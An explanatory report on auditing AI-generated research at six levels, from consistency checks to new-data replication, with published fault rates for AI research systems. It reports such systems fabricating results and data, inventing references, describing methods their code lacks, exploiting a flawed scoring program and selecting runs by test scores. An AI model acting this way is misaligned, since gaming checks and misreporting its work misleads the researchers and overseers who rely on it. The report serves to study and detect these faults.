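# Graded audits of AI-generated research, from code review to replication

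## What does it mean to audit AI-generated research at several levels?

A graded audit of a research study is a series of checks, ranging from quick comparisons between files to a complete repeat of the experiment. Later checks generally take more time or money, and each tests a different reason to believe the study's results. Scientists have long checked one another's work in these ways. They now need to do the same for AI-generated research, because software built on language models produces complete studies, with code, results and a paper, faster than people can examine them.

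Kong, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *AI for Auto-Research*, a survey of the field up to June 2026, put the cost of a paper from the AI Scientist, an early system, at roughly $15. They also describe FARS, a system that produced 100 papers in 228 hours, or nine and a half days. If one person could check a paper each working day, which is optimistic for anything beyond a careful skim, checking all 100 would take twenty working weeks. Barnes (2026), in *Integrating AI Coding Agents Into Scientific Research*, describes the same imbalance in astronomy, where an agent can write thousands of lines of working code in minutes, but validating them can take days or weeks because a human developer still has to be convinced that the code is right. This is a practitioner's estimate, not a measurement, but it fits the survey's broader finding that AI systems produce plausible research faster than they can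 show it to be correct.

So auditors can't check every study thoroughly, and a limited check of each one leaves some questions unanswered. Grading is a way to choose which checks each study gets.

### What an AI research system hands over

In this report, an AI research system is software built on language models that carries out most or all of a study, from the idea to the written paper. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) uses a broader definition, which includes any such software that runs at least one stage of research and chooses its own next action within that stage. The AI Scientist meets the stricter definition. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Clune, 2026) describes how it generates ideas, writes code, runs experiments, analyses the data, writes the manuscript and then reviews it. One of its manuscripts passed the first round of peer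 review at a machine-learning workshop that accepts 70 percent of submissions.

People still supply some of the starting material, and the amount varies. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) reports that data-to-paper receives a dataset and a goal, while ScientistTwo receives problems from published papers, along with their datasets and metrics. An auditor wants to know early where a dataset came from, because one from a published paper can be checked against an original outside the system's own files, while one the system gathered itself may have no such original.

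In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (Fujimura, 2026), a human sets the research area in a sentence or two. A coding agent running the model gpt-6.1-sol then writes candidate questions, selects one, carries out the study and writes the paper, with twelve hours allowed for the first draft. A second model criticises the shortlisted questions. A reviewer from another model family, Claude Opus 5.5, re-runs the draft's computations and writes a review, and the research agent has two hours to respond. Fujimura reports that five consecutive runs each produced a finished paper, with no research advice from a person and all the local computation on one laptop.

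Each run leaves more behind than a paper:

- the plans, which the agent has to commit to the record before the experiments that use them;
- a timeline of events, with every input from outside;
- each claim, with its evidence and a note on whether it is exploratory;
- every call to an outside model, with the request, the response and the cost;
- a description of the computing environment, and a list of file hashes (short fingerprints that change if a file changes);
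- a single script that regenerates the reported numbers, tables and figures without calling any AI model.

This is an unusually full artefact bundle. Here, an artefact bundle means everything that the producer of a study hands over for audit: paper, code, data, run logs, result files, bibliography and, if someone has kept it, the record of prompts. The term builds on usage in computing, where *Artifact Review and Badging* (2020), which sets out how the journals and conferences of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) vet such material, defines an artefact as a digital object that the authors created for the study or that the experiment generated. A good bundle also includes provenance, a record that traces a claim in the paper back to the run, file or source it came from.

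Most bundles contain less than Fujimura's. Ding and colleagues examined 24 working systems and found that 83 percent released code, but only 38 percent released the random seeds or execution traces that another person would need to repeat a run. (A seed is the starting number for a program's random choices, and the same seed should produce the same choices again.) Missing files limit which checks an auditor can do. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) comes with a research log, a data file covering every hypothesis, and the scripts that draw the figures, but it omits the full training code until acceptance to keep the submission anonymous. Until then, an auditor can redraw every figure from the data file but cannot re-run any of the training that produced its numbers.

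### The six levels

An audit level is one kind of check, defined by what the auditor has access to and what he or it does with it (the auditor may be a person or a program). Six levels recur throughout:

| Level | Held fixed | Changed | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency check | The whole bundle | Nothing; ordinary code compares its parts with each other or with an outside database | Do paper, logs, result files and references agree? |
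| Reading | The whole bundle | Nothing; a person or a model inspects it without running the study | Is the method sound, and does the code do what the paper describes? |
| Re-execution | Code, data and settings | Who runs the code, and usually the machine | Does the supplied code produce the reported result? |
| Robustness check | The research question, the data and most of the code | Seeds, settings or defensible analysis choices | Does the result survive choices that could reasonably have gone another way? |
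| Independent rebuild | The method as the paper describes it, and usually the data | All of the code, which the auditor writes anew | Does the described method give the result without the original code? |
| New-data replication | The research question and, as far as practical, the method | The data or the experiment, which the auditor collects or performs afresh | Does the finding hold beyond the data that first produced it? |

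This list is a synthesis made for this reference, not a standard, and published schemes divide and number the levels differently. The levels are ordered only roughly by effort, since re-running a study on a laptop may take less effort than reading its code properly.

In an invented example, a system writes a paper claiming that its new program sorts 84.2 percent of test documents into the right category, against 81.0 percent for an older program. A consistency check looks for 84.2 in the result file and the log, and looks up each reference in a bibliographic database. If the log has 82.4, the check has found a fault without anyone having to exercise judgment. *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim* (2026) describes a real audit made largely of such comparisons. It checked whether the functions named in the report exist in the source files, whether the parameters match the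 configuration and whether a PDF exists for each reference. The audit found no substantive mismatch. However, a PDF can exist without supporting the sentence that cites it, and the paper states that this audit does not replace its separate audit of the claims.

Finding that out takes reading. In the invented case, a reader opens the evaluation code and notices that some of the test documents were also in the training set, so the program had been trained on the answers. Comparing the files in the bundle would not reveal this, because they all agree, and neither would rerunning the code, which would return 84.2 again. But reading alone can miss problems that running the code would catch. *FactReview* (2026), which presents a system for checking the claims in research papers, warns that AI reviewers sometimes accept a reported experiment without testing whether the supplied code produces the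 result. A reading can also be limited to the paper, which in this case would probably not have exposed the overlap.

Re-execution can catch a number that the code never produced, even when the same wrong result appears in the log, the result file and the paper, which a consistency check would miss. But if the code prints the false number instead of computing it, only someone who reads the code will notice. In Fujimura's runs, the reviewer checked the same drafts at two levels, recomputing the results in every first draft and still finding problems of interpretation, which the research agent then fixed. The verification script makes no AI calls, so where a result depended on a model's answers, the re-run has to use stored answers. Asking the model again would be a robustness check.

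Different results in the same paper can also reach different audit levels. *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* (2026) describes an agent that checks the submitted code against the paper, compares the code's outputs with the reported results where running it is feasible, and lists the results that remain unverified. The statement "the paper passed re-execution" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which results passed.

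A robustness check on the invented paper might train both programs with ten other seeds. If the 3.2-point lead disappears in half of the runs, the original figure was real but the claim of superiority was weak. The choice of analysis can matter as much as the seed. FORRT's *Understanding Reproductions and Replications*, a chapter of a handbook on repeating studies, describes an experiment in which 29 teams received the same data and were asked whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. Twenty teams reported a significant positive effect and nine did not. Re-executing one team's code would have shown only that it produces that team's answer, not whether the other teams' analyses agree.

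In an independent rebuild, a programmer who has seen the paper but not the code writes new code for the whole method. Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents this task in social science, providing the methods and data but not the original code. If the results agree, that is good evidence that the original result does not depend on a quirk of its program. Disagreement is harder to interpret because the original may contain a bug, the paper may leave out a step, or the rebuilder may have made a mistake. If the rebuilder reuses flawed test documents, the rebuild will have the same flaw.

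New-data replication removes that last dependence. The auditor collects new documents, has people label them and tests both programs again. Even here, a failure does not prove that the original study was flawed. The National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) points out that a result may fail to replicate because of simple mistakes, bias or fraud, but also because of a real source of variation that nobody had known about.

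Passing a more demanding level also does not imply passing the less demanding ones. A finding can hold up on new data even if its paper misquotes its own log and cites a reference that does not exist. Barnes acknowledges the same limit in a six-step scale of trust for AI-assisted work. On the highest step, independent researchers have regenerated the result with several AI agents, but it may still be wrong about the world because the observations are corrupt or the agents share a bug.

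### Reproduce and replicate

Researchers don't agree on the meanings of "reproduce" and "replicate", the two words they use most for these checks. Barba (2018), in *Terminologies for Reproducible Research*, surveyed their use across disciplines and found that some groups treat them as synonyms, while the rest fall into two camps with opposite definitions.

This report follows the National Academies' definitions of reproducibility and replicability. Reproducing a result means obtaining a consistent result from the same input data, code and conditions of analysis, so re-execution is an attempt to reproduce. Replicating it means obtaining a consistent result in a new study with its own data.

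The ACM originally used the two terms the other way round. Under the badges it introduced in 2016, a result was "replicated" if another team obtained it with the help of the authors' artefacts, and "reproduced" if the team did so without them. ACM's *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020) announced that the society would swap the two terms to match other fields. A badge from before mid-May 2020 therefore uses the old definitions, so anyone relying on one has to check its date.

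Some of the difference remains after the swap. ACM now uses "replicability" for cases where an independent group obtains the same result with artefacts "which they develop completely independently", and those artefacts need not include new data. This definition is closer to an independent rebuild than to a new-data replication. A rebuild on the original data fits neither of the National Academies' terms, because the code is new and the data are old. FORRT would class it as a reproduction because the data are the same, and Kohler and colleagues also write that they "reproduce" results this way. Where the distinction matters, naming the level is safer than writing "reproduce" or "replicate".

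### Recall and false-flag rate

A check can miss faulty items or flag sound ones, so describing its errors takes two numbers. Recall is the share of faulty items that the check flags, and the false-flag rate is the share of sound items that it flags.

Suppose 20 of 100 papers contain a serious fault. A check flags 16 of the 20 faulty papers and 8 of the 80 sound ones. Its recall is 16/20, or 80 percent, and its false-flag rate is 8/80, or 10 percent. A third of the 24 flags are false alarms, and 4 faulty papers remain among the 76 that the check let through. Neither rate is enough on its own, because a program that flags every paper has a recall of 100 percent.

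The value of a flag also depends on how common faults are. If only 10 of the 100 papers are faulty and the check is as good as before, it flags 8 of those 10 and 9 of the 90 sound papers, so 9 of its 17 flags are false. This is one reason the actual fault rates of AI-generated studies matter to an auditor.

Recall always refers to a particular kind of fault. A consistency check might catch nearly every number that differs between paper and log but would catch no cases of test data leaking into training.

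Published audits often report precision, the share of flags that are correct, instead of the false-flag rate, and the two can differ greatly. In *ReproBridge* (2026), a study of how to package machine-learning research so that others can re-run it, two people verified the outcomes of 409 tasks carried out with the improved packages and confirmed six as invalid. An auditor based on the coding agent Codex had flagged six outcomes, five of them correctly, and had missed one invalid outcome. Its recall and precision were therefore both 83 percent, but it wrongly flagged only one of the 403 valid outcomes, a false-flag rate of about 0.25 percent. Because there were only six invalid outcomes, one more miss would have cut recall to 67 percent.

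## What goes wrong in AI-generated studies, and how often?

Published fault rates for AI-generated research range from under 1 percent to more than 80 percent. They depend on which system did the research, what the auditors counted as a fault, and whether they counted individual claims or whole papers. For someone planning an audit, an average rate is less useful than knowing which faults recur and what causes them.

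In *ScientistOne*, Google researchers Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues (2026) made one of the most detailed comparisons. They audited 75 papers using a rule they call Chain-of-Evidence, under which every claim in a paper must be traceable to its source. Five AI research systems, all running on Gemini 3.1 Pro, each wrote three papers on each of five tasks. The tasks are optimisation problems from computer systems research, such as scheduling database transactions or cutting the cost of sending data through cloud networks. Each task has an evaluator, a fixed program that scores any solution.

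The audit makes four checks:

- Score verification re-runs the submitted code on the evaluator and compares the result with the score in the paper, allowing for noise.
- For specification violations, language-model judges read the code and look for broken task rules, such as stored answers to known test cases. At least three of five judges must agree.
- Reference verification looks up every bibliography entry in academic databases, and a language model decides the near-misses.
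- For method-code alignment, language-model judges compare the method section with the code. A paper fails only if it describes a fundamentally different algorithm.

| System | Scores that reproduced | Papers that broke task rules | Invented references | Methods that matched the code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Scientist v2 | 5 of 12 | 10 of 15 | 0 of 159 | 5 of 15 |
| AutoResearchClaw | 5 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 3 of 196 | 3 of 15 |
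| DeepScientist | 11 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 42 of 201 | 5 of 15 |
| AI-Researcher | 9 of 12 | 1 of 15 | 21 of 222 | 12 of 15 |
| ScientistOne | 12 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 337 | 14 of 15 |

The first check covers only 12 papers per system because it excludes one task where the score depends partly on hardware speed. A good result on one check is weak evidence of good results on the others. Almost all of DeepScientist's scores reproduced, but a fifth of its references don't exist and two-thirds of its method sections don't match its code.

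The auditors built ScientistOne and designed it to satisfy the rule that the audit checks. One of its components compares each claim with its stated evidence before the paper is final, much as the audit does afterwards. ScientistOne's lead suggests that this design works on these tasks, but the table isn't an independent ranking. Human reviewers examined every flag from the first three checks and removed the false alarms. They examined only a sample of the method-code verdicts and did not estimate how many faults the audit missed.

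AI Scientist v2 was also poorly suited to the tasks. It is built to train machine-learning models, and most of its first runs did that instead of solving the problem, until the auditors rewrote its goals. This adaptation caused much of its rule-breaking and some of the mismatch between its stated methods and its code. Meng and colleagues advise leaving it out of comparisons on those two checks.

### Invented references

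DeepScientist and AI-Researcher produced invented references because they let the model write the bibliography from memory, which yields plausible titles of papers that don't exist. ScientistOne and AI Scientist v2 take their references from database searches, and neither had any invented ones.

AutoResearchClaw's three cases all come from one human mistake. Its developers ship the software with a hand-written list of important papers, and one entry has the wrong title for a real 2013 paper. The system copied that entry into three bibliographies.

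The check only establishes that a cited work exists, so these rates say nothing about how often the references support the text.

### Numbers that do not reproduce

Meng and colleagues sorted 22 confirmed score errors by cause, including some from the task omitted from the table. In 13 of them, the paper and the code measured the same thing but gave different values. Nine of those differences were within 5 percent. Ordinary variation between seeds could produce differences that small, but in all nine the paper's score was better than the re-run's.

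AI Scientist v2 made four errors by attributing a score to the wrong run. The model that writes its papers receives summaries from every stage, including side experiments that alter one component to measure its effect. One paper reports 25.39, which came from one of these side experiments, but the submitted code scores 22.79. In another of the four, the misattributed score was lower than the correct one, so the system was not always picking the best figure.

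A DeepScientist paper treated a cost as a measure where higher is better, so its worst result appeared to be its best. An AutoResearchClaw paper reported a score of 1,538,006.69 on a scale that runs from 0 to 1. It had used an internal measure instead, and was coherent on those terms, with a baseline and a sensible comparison. Its submitted code crashed when the auditors ran it.

A failed re-run doesn't always mean the reported score is false. Several AutoResearchClaw programs crashed because helper files they needed were missing at re-evaluation. Two AI Scientist v2 programs skipped their own tuning step because of a setting in the auditors' test environment. Failures like these come from the bundle or the set-up, and the original run may well have produced the reported score.

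Wrongly attached numbers also turn up outside Google's audit. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) studied a benchmark called Into the Unknown, in which nine agents each attempted fifteen open research problems. A language-model judge passed only 21 of the 135 submissions on integrity. The researchers then labelled 256 numerical claims from 18 submissions by hand. About four in five of the unsupported numbers were in the agent's files but belonged to a different experiment, metric or run. Searching the files for the number would therefore miss most of these errors.

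The figure of 21 in 135 is uncertain. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues had a second judge, built on another company's model, grade 30 of the submissions, it passed twice as many as the first judge had. The finding about misplaced numbers comes from human labels rather than either judge, but the sample was small.

Older systems had similar problems. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) cites a 2025 evaluation by Beel and colleagues in which five of twelve experiments failed to run and four of the seven resulting manuscripts contained wrong or invented numbers.

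### Methods described but not coded

The judges in Google's audit found a mismatch between method and code in 26 of 60 papers, excluding those from AI Scientist v2. AutoResearchClaw did worst, with mismatches in 12 of its 15 papers. It writes code and papers in separate phases, and the writing phase has no information about how the program works, so the model invents an algorithm to fit the project's description. One of these papers introduces a scheduler called STAR, with a compact encoding for detecting conflicts and a formula that replaces the full simulation and takes less compute, but the code contains neither the encoding nor the formula. The paper's score was within 3 percent of the re-run, so an auditor who checked only the score would have found little wrong.

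ScientistOne's one failure was of the same kind. Its paper described a "hybrid neuro-symbolic solver" guided by a language model, but the code was a fixed routing procedure that never called one. But *Science One Framework* (Meng and Pfister, 2026), Google's public summary of the work, uses the same phrase as an example of what the competing systems got wrong.

Trehan and Chopra (2026), in *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, show how such a gap can arise during a project. Three of their four attempts at autonomous research failed, and all three suffered from what they call implementation drift, in which the coding agent replaces a planned method that proves difficult with something simpler and more familiar. In one attempt, the plan combined a learned model of an environment with tree search. Training hit a time limit after 1 percent of its steps. The agent treated the delay as an error and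 rewrote the program around a standard method. A paper written from the original plan would then describe a method that the code no longer contained.

The same fault occurs outside computing. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes a study of two historical texts in which the agent claimed to have catalogued 30 passages in one and 14 in the other as a robustness check. No such catalogue existed; the code held 10 and 11 features, and the agent had assigned all the scores itself. A model acting as judge gave the report full marks.

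### Exploiting the scoring program

A system can also raise its score without solving the problem. In LLM-SQL, one of the five tasks in Google's audit, the system must find a way to arrange a table so that a language model can reuse text it has already processed. The evaluator counts rows and characters but doesn't check that each value stays in its own column. A program can therefore improve its score by moving values between columns, which ruins the table.

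AI-Researcher, DeepScientist and ScientistOne each found this trick independently. Most of the five judges flagged AI-Researcher's version, but only two flagged DeepScientist's and one flagged ScientistOne's, so the table lists no violations for the latter two. Meng and colleagues disclose this. ScientistOne's 0 of 15 therefore reflects the judges' majority votes and doesn't show that its work was free of violations. Re-running the code doesn't expose the trick, because the shuffled table earns the same score each time.

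More searching seems to produce more gaming of the metric. Meng and colleagues let ScientistOne try 4, 8 and then 20 versions of a solution at each step of its search. On LLM-SQL, the share of attempts that their auditor flagged for gaming the metric rose from about zero to 50 and then 70 percent. These were single runs, so the exact percentages mean little, but a system that gets more feedback from a flawed evaluator has more chances to find the flaw.

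### How common are the faults, claim by claim?

One false sentence and a wholly invented experiment both count as one bad paper in a paper-level audit. Chen, Zhao and colleagues, in *FABSCORE*, count single claims instead. A coding agent extracts every numerical result from a paper's tables and results section, along with the figure labels. It reads the code and logs for each claim, runs the code where reading doesn't settle the matter, and assigns one of six verdicts:

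- verified;
- data fabrication, where the code uses different data from those in the paper;
- experiment fabrication, where the code carries out a different procedure;
- result fabrication, where the reported result differs from what the code produced;
- no code files;
- insufficient evidence.

If several kinds of fabrication apply to a claim, it gets the one that comes first in this order. The last two verdicts both mean that the agent could not verify the claim. "Fabrication" here does not imply intent, so an ordinary programming bug can count.

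Chen and colleagues applied FabScore to 144 papers containing 6,978 claims. The papers came from three research systems and from Agents4Science, a 2025 conference for papers with AI as the main author. Overall, the agent verified 50.0 percent of the claims, could not verify 28.8 percent and judged 21.2 percent fabricated.

| Source | Papers | Claims | Verified | Unverifiable | Fabricated | Papers with at least one fabrication |
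|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Scientist | 30 | 1,271 | 82.5% | 3.6% | 13.9% | 43.3% |
| MLR-Agent | 30 | 530 | 41.7% | 7.4% | 50.9% | 50.0% |
| Agents4Science, accepted | 27 | 2,438 | 19.8% | 68.5% | 11.7% | 59.3% |
| Agents4Science, rejected | 27 | 1,387 | 30.0% | 16.5% | 53.6% | 81.5% |
| FARS | 30 | 1,352 | 97.9% | 1.7% | 0.4% | 10.0% |

The accepted conference papers look better than they should because the agent could not verify two-thirds of their claims. Of the claims it could decide, 37 percent were fabricated. When a paper's bundle contains little material, its measured fault rate can be lower simply because the auditor has less to check.

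FARS, the newest of the systems, did far better than the rest. In *FARS* (2026), human reviewers also compared each paper's claims with its code, logs and raw outputs, and 21 of their 282 reviews mentioned fabricated results. In 16 of those 21, the reviewer judged it a formal violation. These figures count reviews, not papers, so they can't be compared directly with FabScore's percentages, but both audits found some fabrication in FARS's output and found it fairly uncommon.

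FabScore's flags are reliable when it runs on the coding agent Claude Code. Six researchers checked this version's verdicts on 30 of the papers and confirmed 142 of 144 fabrications, a precision of 98.6 percent. Chen and colleagues did not measure recall, because finding every fabrication by hand would take too much work. But a version built on Codex flagged 337 claims in the same 30 papers, and the researchers confirmed 270. If both agents divided the papers into claims in the same way, the Claude Code version found at most 53 percent of the real fabrications. That version also produced the results for all 144 papers, so the 21.2 percent figure is probably too low.

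Of the 1,479 cases, 1,174 were experiment fabrication. In 44.6 percent of these, the code used simulated or fixed values in place of part of the experiment. One conference paper reported a success rate of 85.5 percent, but its evaluation script added random noise to a fixed value of 0.85. Another 24.0 percent of the experiment fabrication cases involved wrong formulas. In most of the 99 data fabrication cases, the system invented data when it could not find the real dataset. A language model sorted the cases by cause, so the shares are approximate.

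The rates above describe systems doing ordinary research tasks. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* also cites SciIntegrity-Bench, where 34.2 percent of 231 runs ended in failure or flawed output. That figure shouldn't serve as an estimate for everyday work, because the benchmark's designers deliberately put the systems in situations that tested their integrity.

### Leakage, metric misuse and after-the-fact selection

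A paper can match its code exactly and still mislead because the experiment's method was flawed. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, tested two open-source systems, Agent Laboratory and AI Scientist v2, for such flaws. They invented a task of classifying strings of coloured shapes by a hidden rule, so that neither system could have encountered it before.

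Data leakage occurs when a model is trained on information from the test data, so that its score overstates how well it handles new cases. To detect it, Luo and colleagues mislabeled 20 or 30 percent of the test items, so that a program without leakage should score no more than about 80 or 70 percent. They ran two AI systems 20 times each and found no case of training on the test data. But both systems sometimes replaced the supplied data with a smaller or artificial set, and they did not always disclose this in their papers. In three such runs, AI Scientist v2 reported 100 percent accuracy.

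Metric misuse means choosing or reporting measures that misrepresent how well a method works. Luo and colleagues gave the systems two equally valid measures and placed the label errors so that one came out lower than the other. Neither system consistently chose the more flattering measure. The order of the instructions affected Agent Laboratory's choice, and when one particular measure came first, it used only that measure in all 20 runs. AI Scientist v2 replaced both requested measures with something else in 16 of 40 runs. This looks more like carelessness than cheating, but readers of the paper still see an arbitrary selection of the results.

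After-the-fact selection means trying several variants, looking at their test results and reporting only the best, which inflates results even if every number is genuine. Suppose that twenty programs each have a true accuracy of 81 percent and that their errors are independent. On 1,000 test documents, chance moves each measured score by about 1.2 points, and the best of the twenty will score about 83.3 percent on average. A paper that reports only that program will show a gain of more than two points that is due entirely to chance.

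Luo and colleagues tested whether AI research systems use test scores to choose among experiments. They gave each system five finished experiments, ranked by their results on the training and validation data, then reversed the test scores so that the top-ranked experiment had the worst one. A system that ignored the test data would not have changed its choice. After the reversal, Agent Laboratory chose the top-ranked experiment in 43.5 percent of trials, down from 78.5 percent. AI Scientist v2 chose it in 31.5 percent, down from 82.0 percent, and chose the bottom-ranked experiment in 49.0 percent, up from zero.

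The choice of datasets can also be biased. AI Scientist v2 made 47.1 percent of its choices from the easiest of five difficulty groups when its instructions listed the best existing score on each dataset, compared with 18.0 percent when they did not.

These controlled tests of two 2025 systems show a tendency but don't give a rate for finished papers. A more recent case suggests the tendency persists. Alfaqeeh and colleagues describe a 2026 study, InnovationEval, in which agents made many nearly identical training runs and submitted the best one for each dataset, mentioning this only in passing or not at all. Little of the claimed improvement remained after the study's author removed the improper selection.

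### Working code, weak research

Research can also fail because the experiments don't answer the question. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. They gave each question to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 of model use, additional computing credits and full web access. The researchers who wrote the papers had spent months on the same questions, and they then graded the results as conference reviewers would.

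The agents did all the engineering without human help. The authors rejected both papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. They found that the choice of data and experiments was unprincipled and that the conclusions did not follow from the evidence.

The agents started well, with ideas close to those of the original authors. They then tested these ideas on small datasets that they had made up or picked by hand, and presented the negative results as findings. A test that small can fail because the idea is wrong or because the test is too weak to show anything, and the evidence in the papers could not show which had happened. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never changed direction afterwards, although they finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. AI reviewers raised many of the objections that the human authors later made, but the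 agents mostly responded by adding caveats to the text.

The sample was only two papers, and the graders knew an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one test with another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in that model's own software, and saw nearly all the same failures. They plan to test newer models, including Opus 5 and Fable 5, so the result may already be out of date for the strongest systems. It still matters for auditing because the code worked, and successfully re-running it would not have exposed the failures.

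### Which level could expose each fault?

Ordinary code can easily find some of these faults. In FabScore's sample, 85.9 percent of the result fabrications contradicted the stored logs or result files. But those contradictions made up only about 177 of the 1,479 fabrications of all kinds, or one in eight. To find most of the others, a person or a model has to read the code.

The table lists the least demanding audit level that could expose each fault, assuming the bundle contains the files that audit needs. It does not show how often that level succeeds in practice.

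| Fault | Cheapest level | What the auditor compares or examines |
|---|---|---|
| Invented reference | Consistency check | The bibliography against academic databases |
| Real reference that does not support the claim | Reading | The cited work against the sentence that cites it |
| Number that contradicts the log or comes from another run | Consistency check | The number against the recorded result of the run it describes |
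| Number that the code does not produce, where the logs are missing or agree with the paper | Re-execution | The reported number against fresh output |
| Method described but not coded, including made-up data and fixed results | Reading | The method section against the code |
| Exploitation of the scoring program | Reading | The code against the rules and purpose of the task |
| Data leakage | Reading | How the code divides and uses the data |
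| Metric misuse | Reading | The reported measures against the research question and the logs |
| After-the-fact selection | Reading, if the logs include every run; otherwise new-data replication | The reported run against all the runs, or the result against fresh data |
| Weak research judgement | Reading, by someone who knows the field | Whether the experiments could answer the question |

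## What do peer review and reproducibility practice already provide?

Few human-written studies go through all six kinds of check. Reviewers read manuscripts, some journals run the code before publication, and a few large projects have reanalysed or repeated hundreds of published studies. This experience shows what each kind of check tends to catch. It also provides pass rates for human-written research, without which a failure rate for AI-generated papers is hard to interpret.

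### Peer review

Journal reviewers usually read only the paper. Brodeur and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science research* that reviewers rarely see the data and code, so major errors can get past them. Most reviewers are unpaid and don't spend long on a review. In one trial at the medical journal BMJ, covered in *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*, a review took a little under two hours on average.

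Researchers have tested peer reviewers by sending them manuscripts with deliberate errors. In *What errors do peer reviewers detect?*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) analysed an experiment with 607 BMJ reviewers and three papers, each containing nine major and five minor errors. According to *Keep calm and carry on*, an article on predatory publishers and peer review, the reviewers found an average of between 2.58 and 3.0 of the nine major errors, or about 30 percent. In an earlier experiment at the Annals of Emergency Medicine, 262 reviewers received a manuscript with ten major errors and missed two-thirds of them.

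A reviewer who misses most of the errors may still reject the paper. In the emergency-medicine experiment, only about 7 percent of reviewers recommended acceptance. One of the BMJ reviewers recalled in Times Higher Education listing three fatal flaws and offering to look for more if the editors wanted a fuller review, but the editors never asked. The number of planted errors reported therefore understates what some reviewers could have found. Auditors need to know whether they are deciding if a paper can be trusted, in which case they can stop at the first fatal flaw, or helping to repair it, which requires the full list.

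Journals also use more than one reviewer. If each independently had a 30 percent chance of finding any given error, three reviewers would together find 1 − 0.7³, or about 66 percent, of the errors. The real figure is probably lower, because all three will tend to miss the errors that are hard to spot.

Reviewers are also more lenient when a study's result is positive. EASE's *Positive-outcome bias in peer review* (2010) summarises a trial by Emerson and colleagues, in which 210 reviewers for two orthopaedic journals each assessed one of two versions of an invented study. The versions differed only in whether the main finding was positive or showed no difference. Each contained five planted errors, which Science News' *Journal bias* describes as subtle. Reviewers found an average of 0.41 errors in the positive version and 0.85 in the other, according to Global Family Doctor's *Positive outcome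 bias in peer review of journal submissions*. They also gave the positive version's methods section a higher score (8.24 against 7.53), although that section was identical in both. A graded audit can guard against this with little extra work by withholding the results until the reader has judged the methods and code.

Training reviewers seems to do little to improve their reviews. *Effects of training on quality of peer review* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2004) tested a workshop and a self-taught package at the BMJ. A later meta-analysis pooled that trial with three others, 616 reviewers in all, and found no effect of training on review quality, though the trials varied a lot and the estimate was imprecise.

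Software can do some of the work that reviewers do badly. NHS's *Effect of revealing authors conflicts of interests in peer review* describes an editorial that cites a study in which 260 readers missed 95 percent of the 39 discrepancies in a clinical trial report. When two numbers conflict, an automated consistency check can find the discrepancy in seconds, leaving the reader more time to assess the study's design.

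### Checklists and badges

NeurIPS requires authors to attach a checklist to every paper. They answer yes, no or not applicable to questions such as whether the claims in the abstract match the results, whether the paper gives enough detail to repeat the experiments, whether the code is available and whether the results come with error bars. They also justify each answer briefly. An honest "no" isn't in itself grounds for rejection. Authors do most of the work, and nobody has to run anything to confirm their answers.

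Some evidence suggests that a checklist helps reviewers. *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers* tested this on 119 manuscripts reporting medical trials. Each manuscript went to an early-career researcher who had never reviewed such a paper, along with a short online training module and a tool based on CONSORT, a reporting standard for randomised trials. The tool covered nine points, such as whether the authors had switched the main outcome. The early-career researchers judged an average of 6.39 of the nine points correctly, compared with 5.03 for the journals' usual peer review. However, they were judging only whether the reports were complete, and a complete report can still contain false findings.

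That limit matters more for AI research systems, since a language model can answer "yes" to any question and write a plausible justification. An audit could still use the checklist if it required every "yes" to cite the file, and preferably the line, that supports it. Ordinary code can then confirm that the file exists, and a reader can open it.

ACM's badges go further, because somebody other than the authors has to look at the artefacts for all but one of them. They already form a graded scheme:

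| Badge | What it certifies | Nearest audit level |
|---|---|---|
| Artifacts Available | The authors' artefacts are in a public archive | None, but the other checks depend on access |
| Artifacts Evaluated: Functional | The artefacts are documented, complete, relevant to the paper and able to run | Reading, with a trial run |
| Artifacts Evaluated: Reusable | The artefacts are also good enough for others to build on | Reading, with a trial run |
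| Results Reproduced | Another team obtained the main results, partly with the authors' artefacts | Re-execution |
| Results Replicated | Another team obtained the main results without the authors' artefacts | Independent rebuild or new-data replication |

Volunteers on a conference's artefact committee usually evaluate the artefacts. A paper can hold one kind of badge without another, so public code that nobody has tried to run can earn "Available". Audits of AI-generated research would do well to grade access, working order and results separately too, because a single overall grade would hide how the work did on each.

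The badges record only successes, so a reader can't tell whether a paper without one failed the evaluation or never went through it. An audit report should therefore also list failed and unattempted checks, as the agent-run audit at a machine-learning conference listed the results it could not verify.

### Data editors

Some journals employ a data editor, who enforces the rules on sharing data and code and checks accepted papers before publication. The best-known example is the American Economic Association, which appointed its first data editor in 2018. Since 2019, his team has checked authors' files before the association's journals publish an empirical paper, in most cases by running the code. If the output doesn't match the paper, the authors have to fix the files or the text. The association pays for the team, and authors spend time preparing a package that someone else can run. A check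 can still be possible when data are confidential, because the journals have used data-use agreements to get access.

Data editors appear to improve sharing. Brodeur and colleagues found that 59 percent of papers in twelve leading economics and political science journals came with a replication folder in 2014, rising to about 90 percent in 2021–2023. At journals that brought in a data editor during that time, much of the improvement came in the first year. Some journals also tightened their sharing rules, so data editors may not account for all of the improvement.

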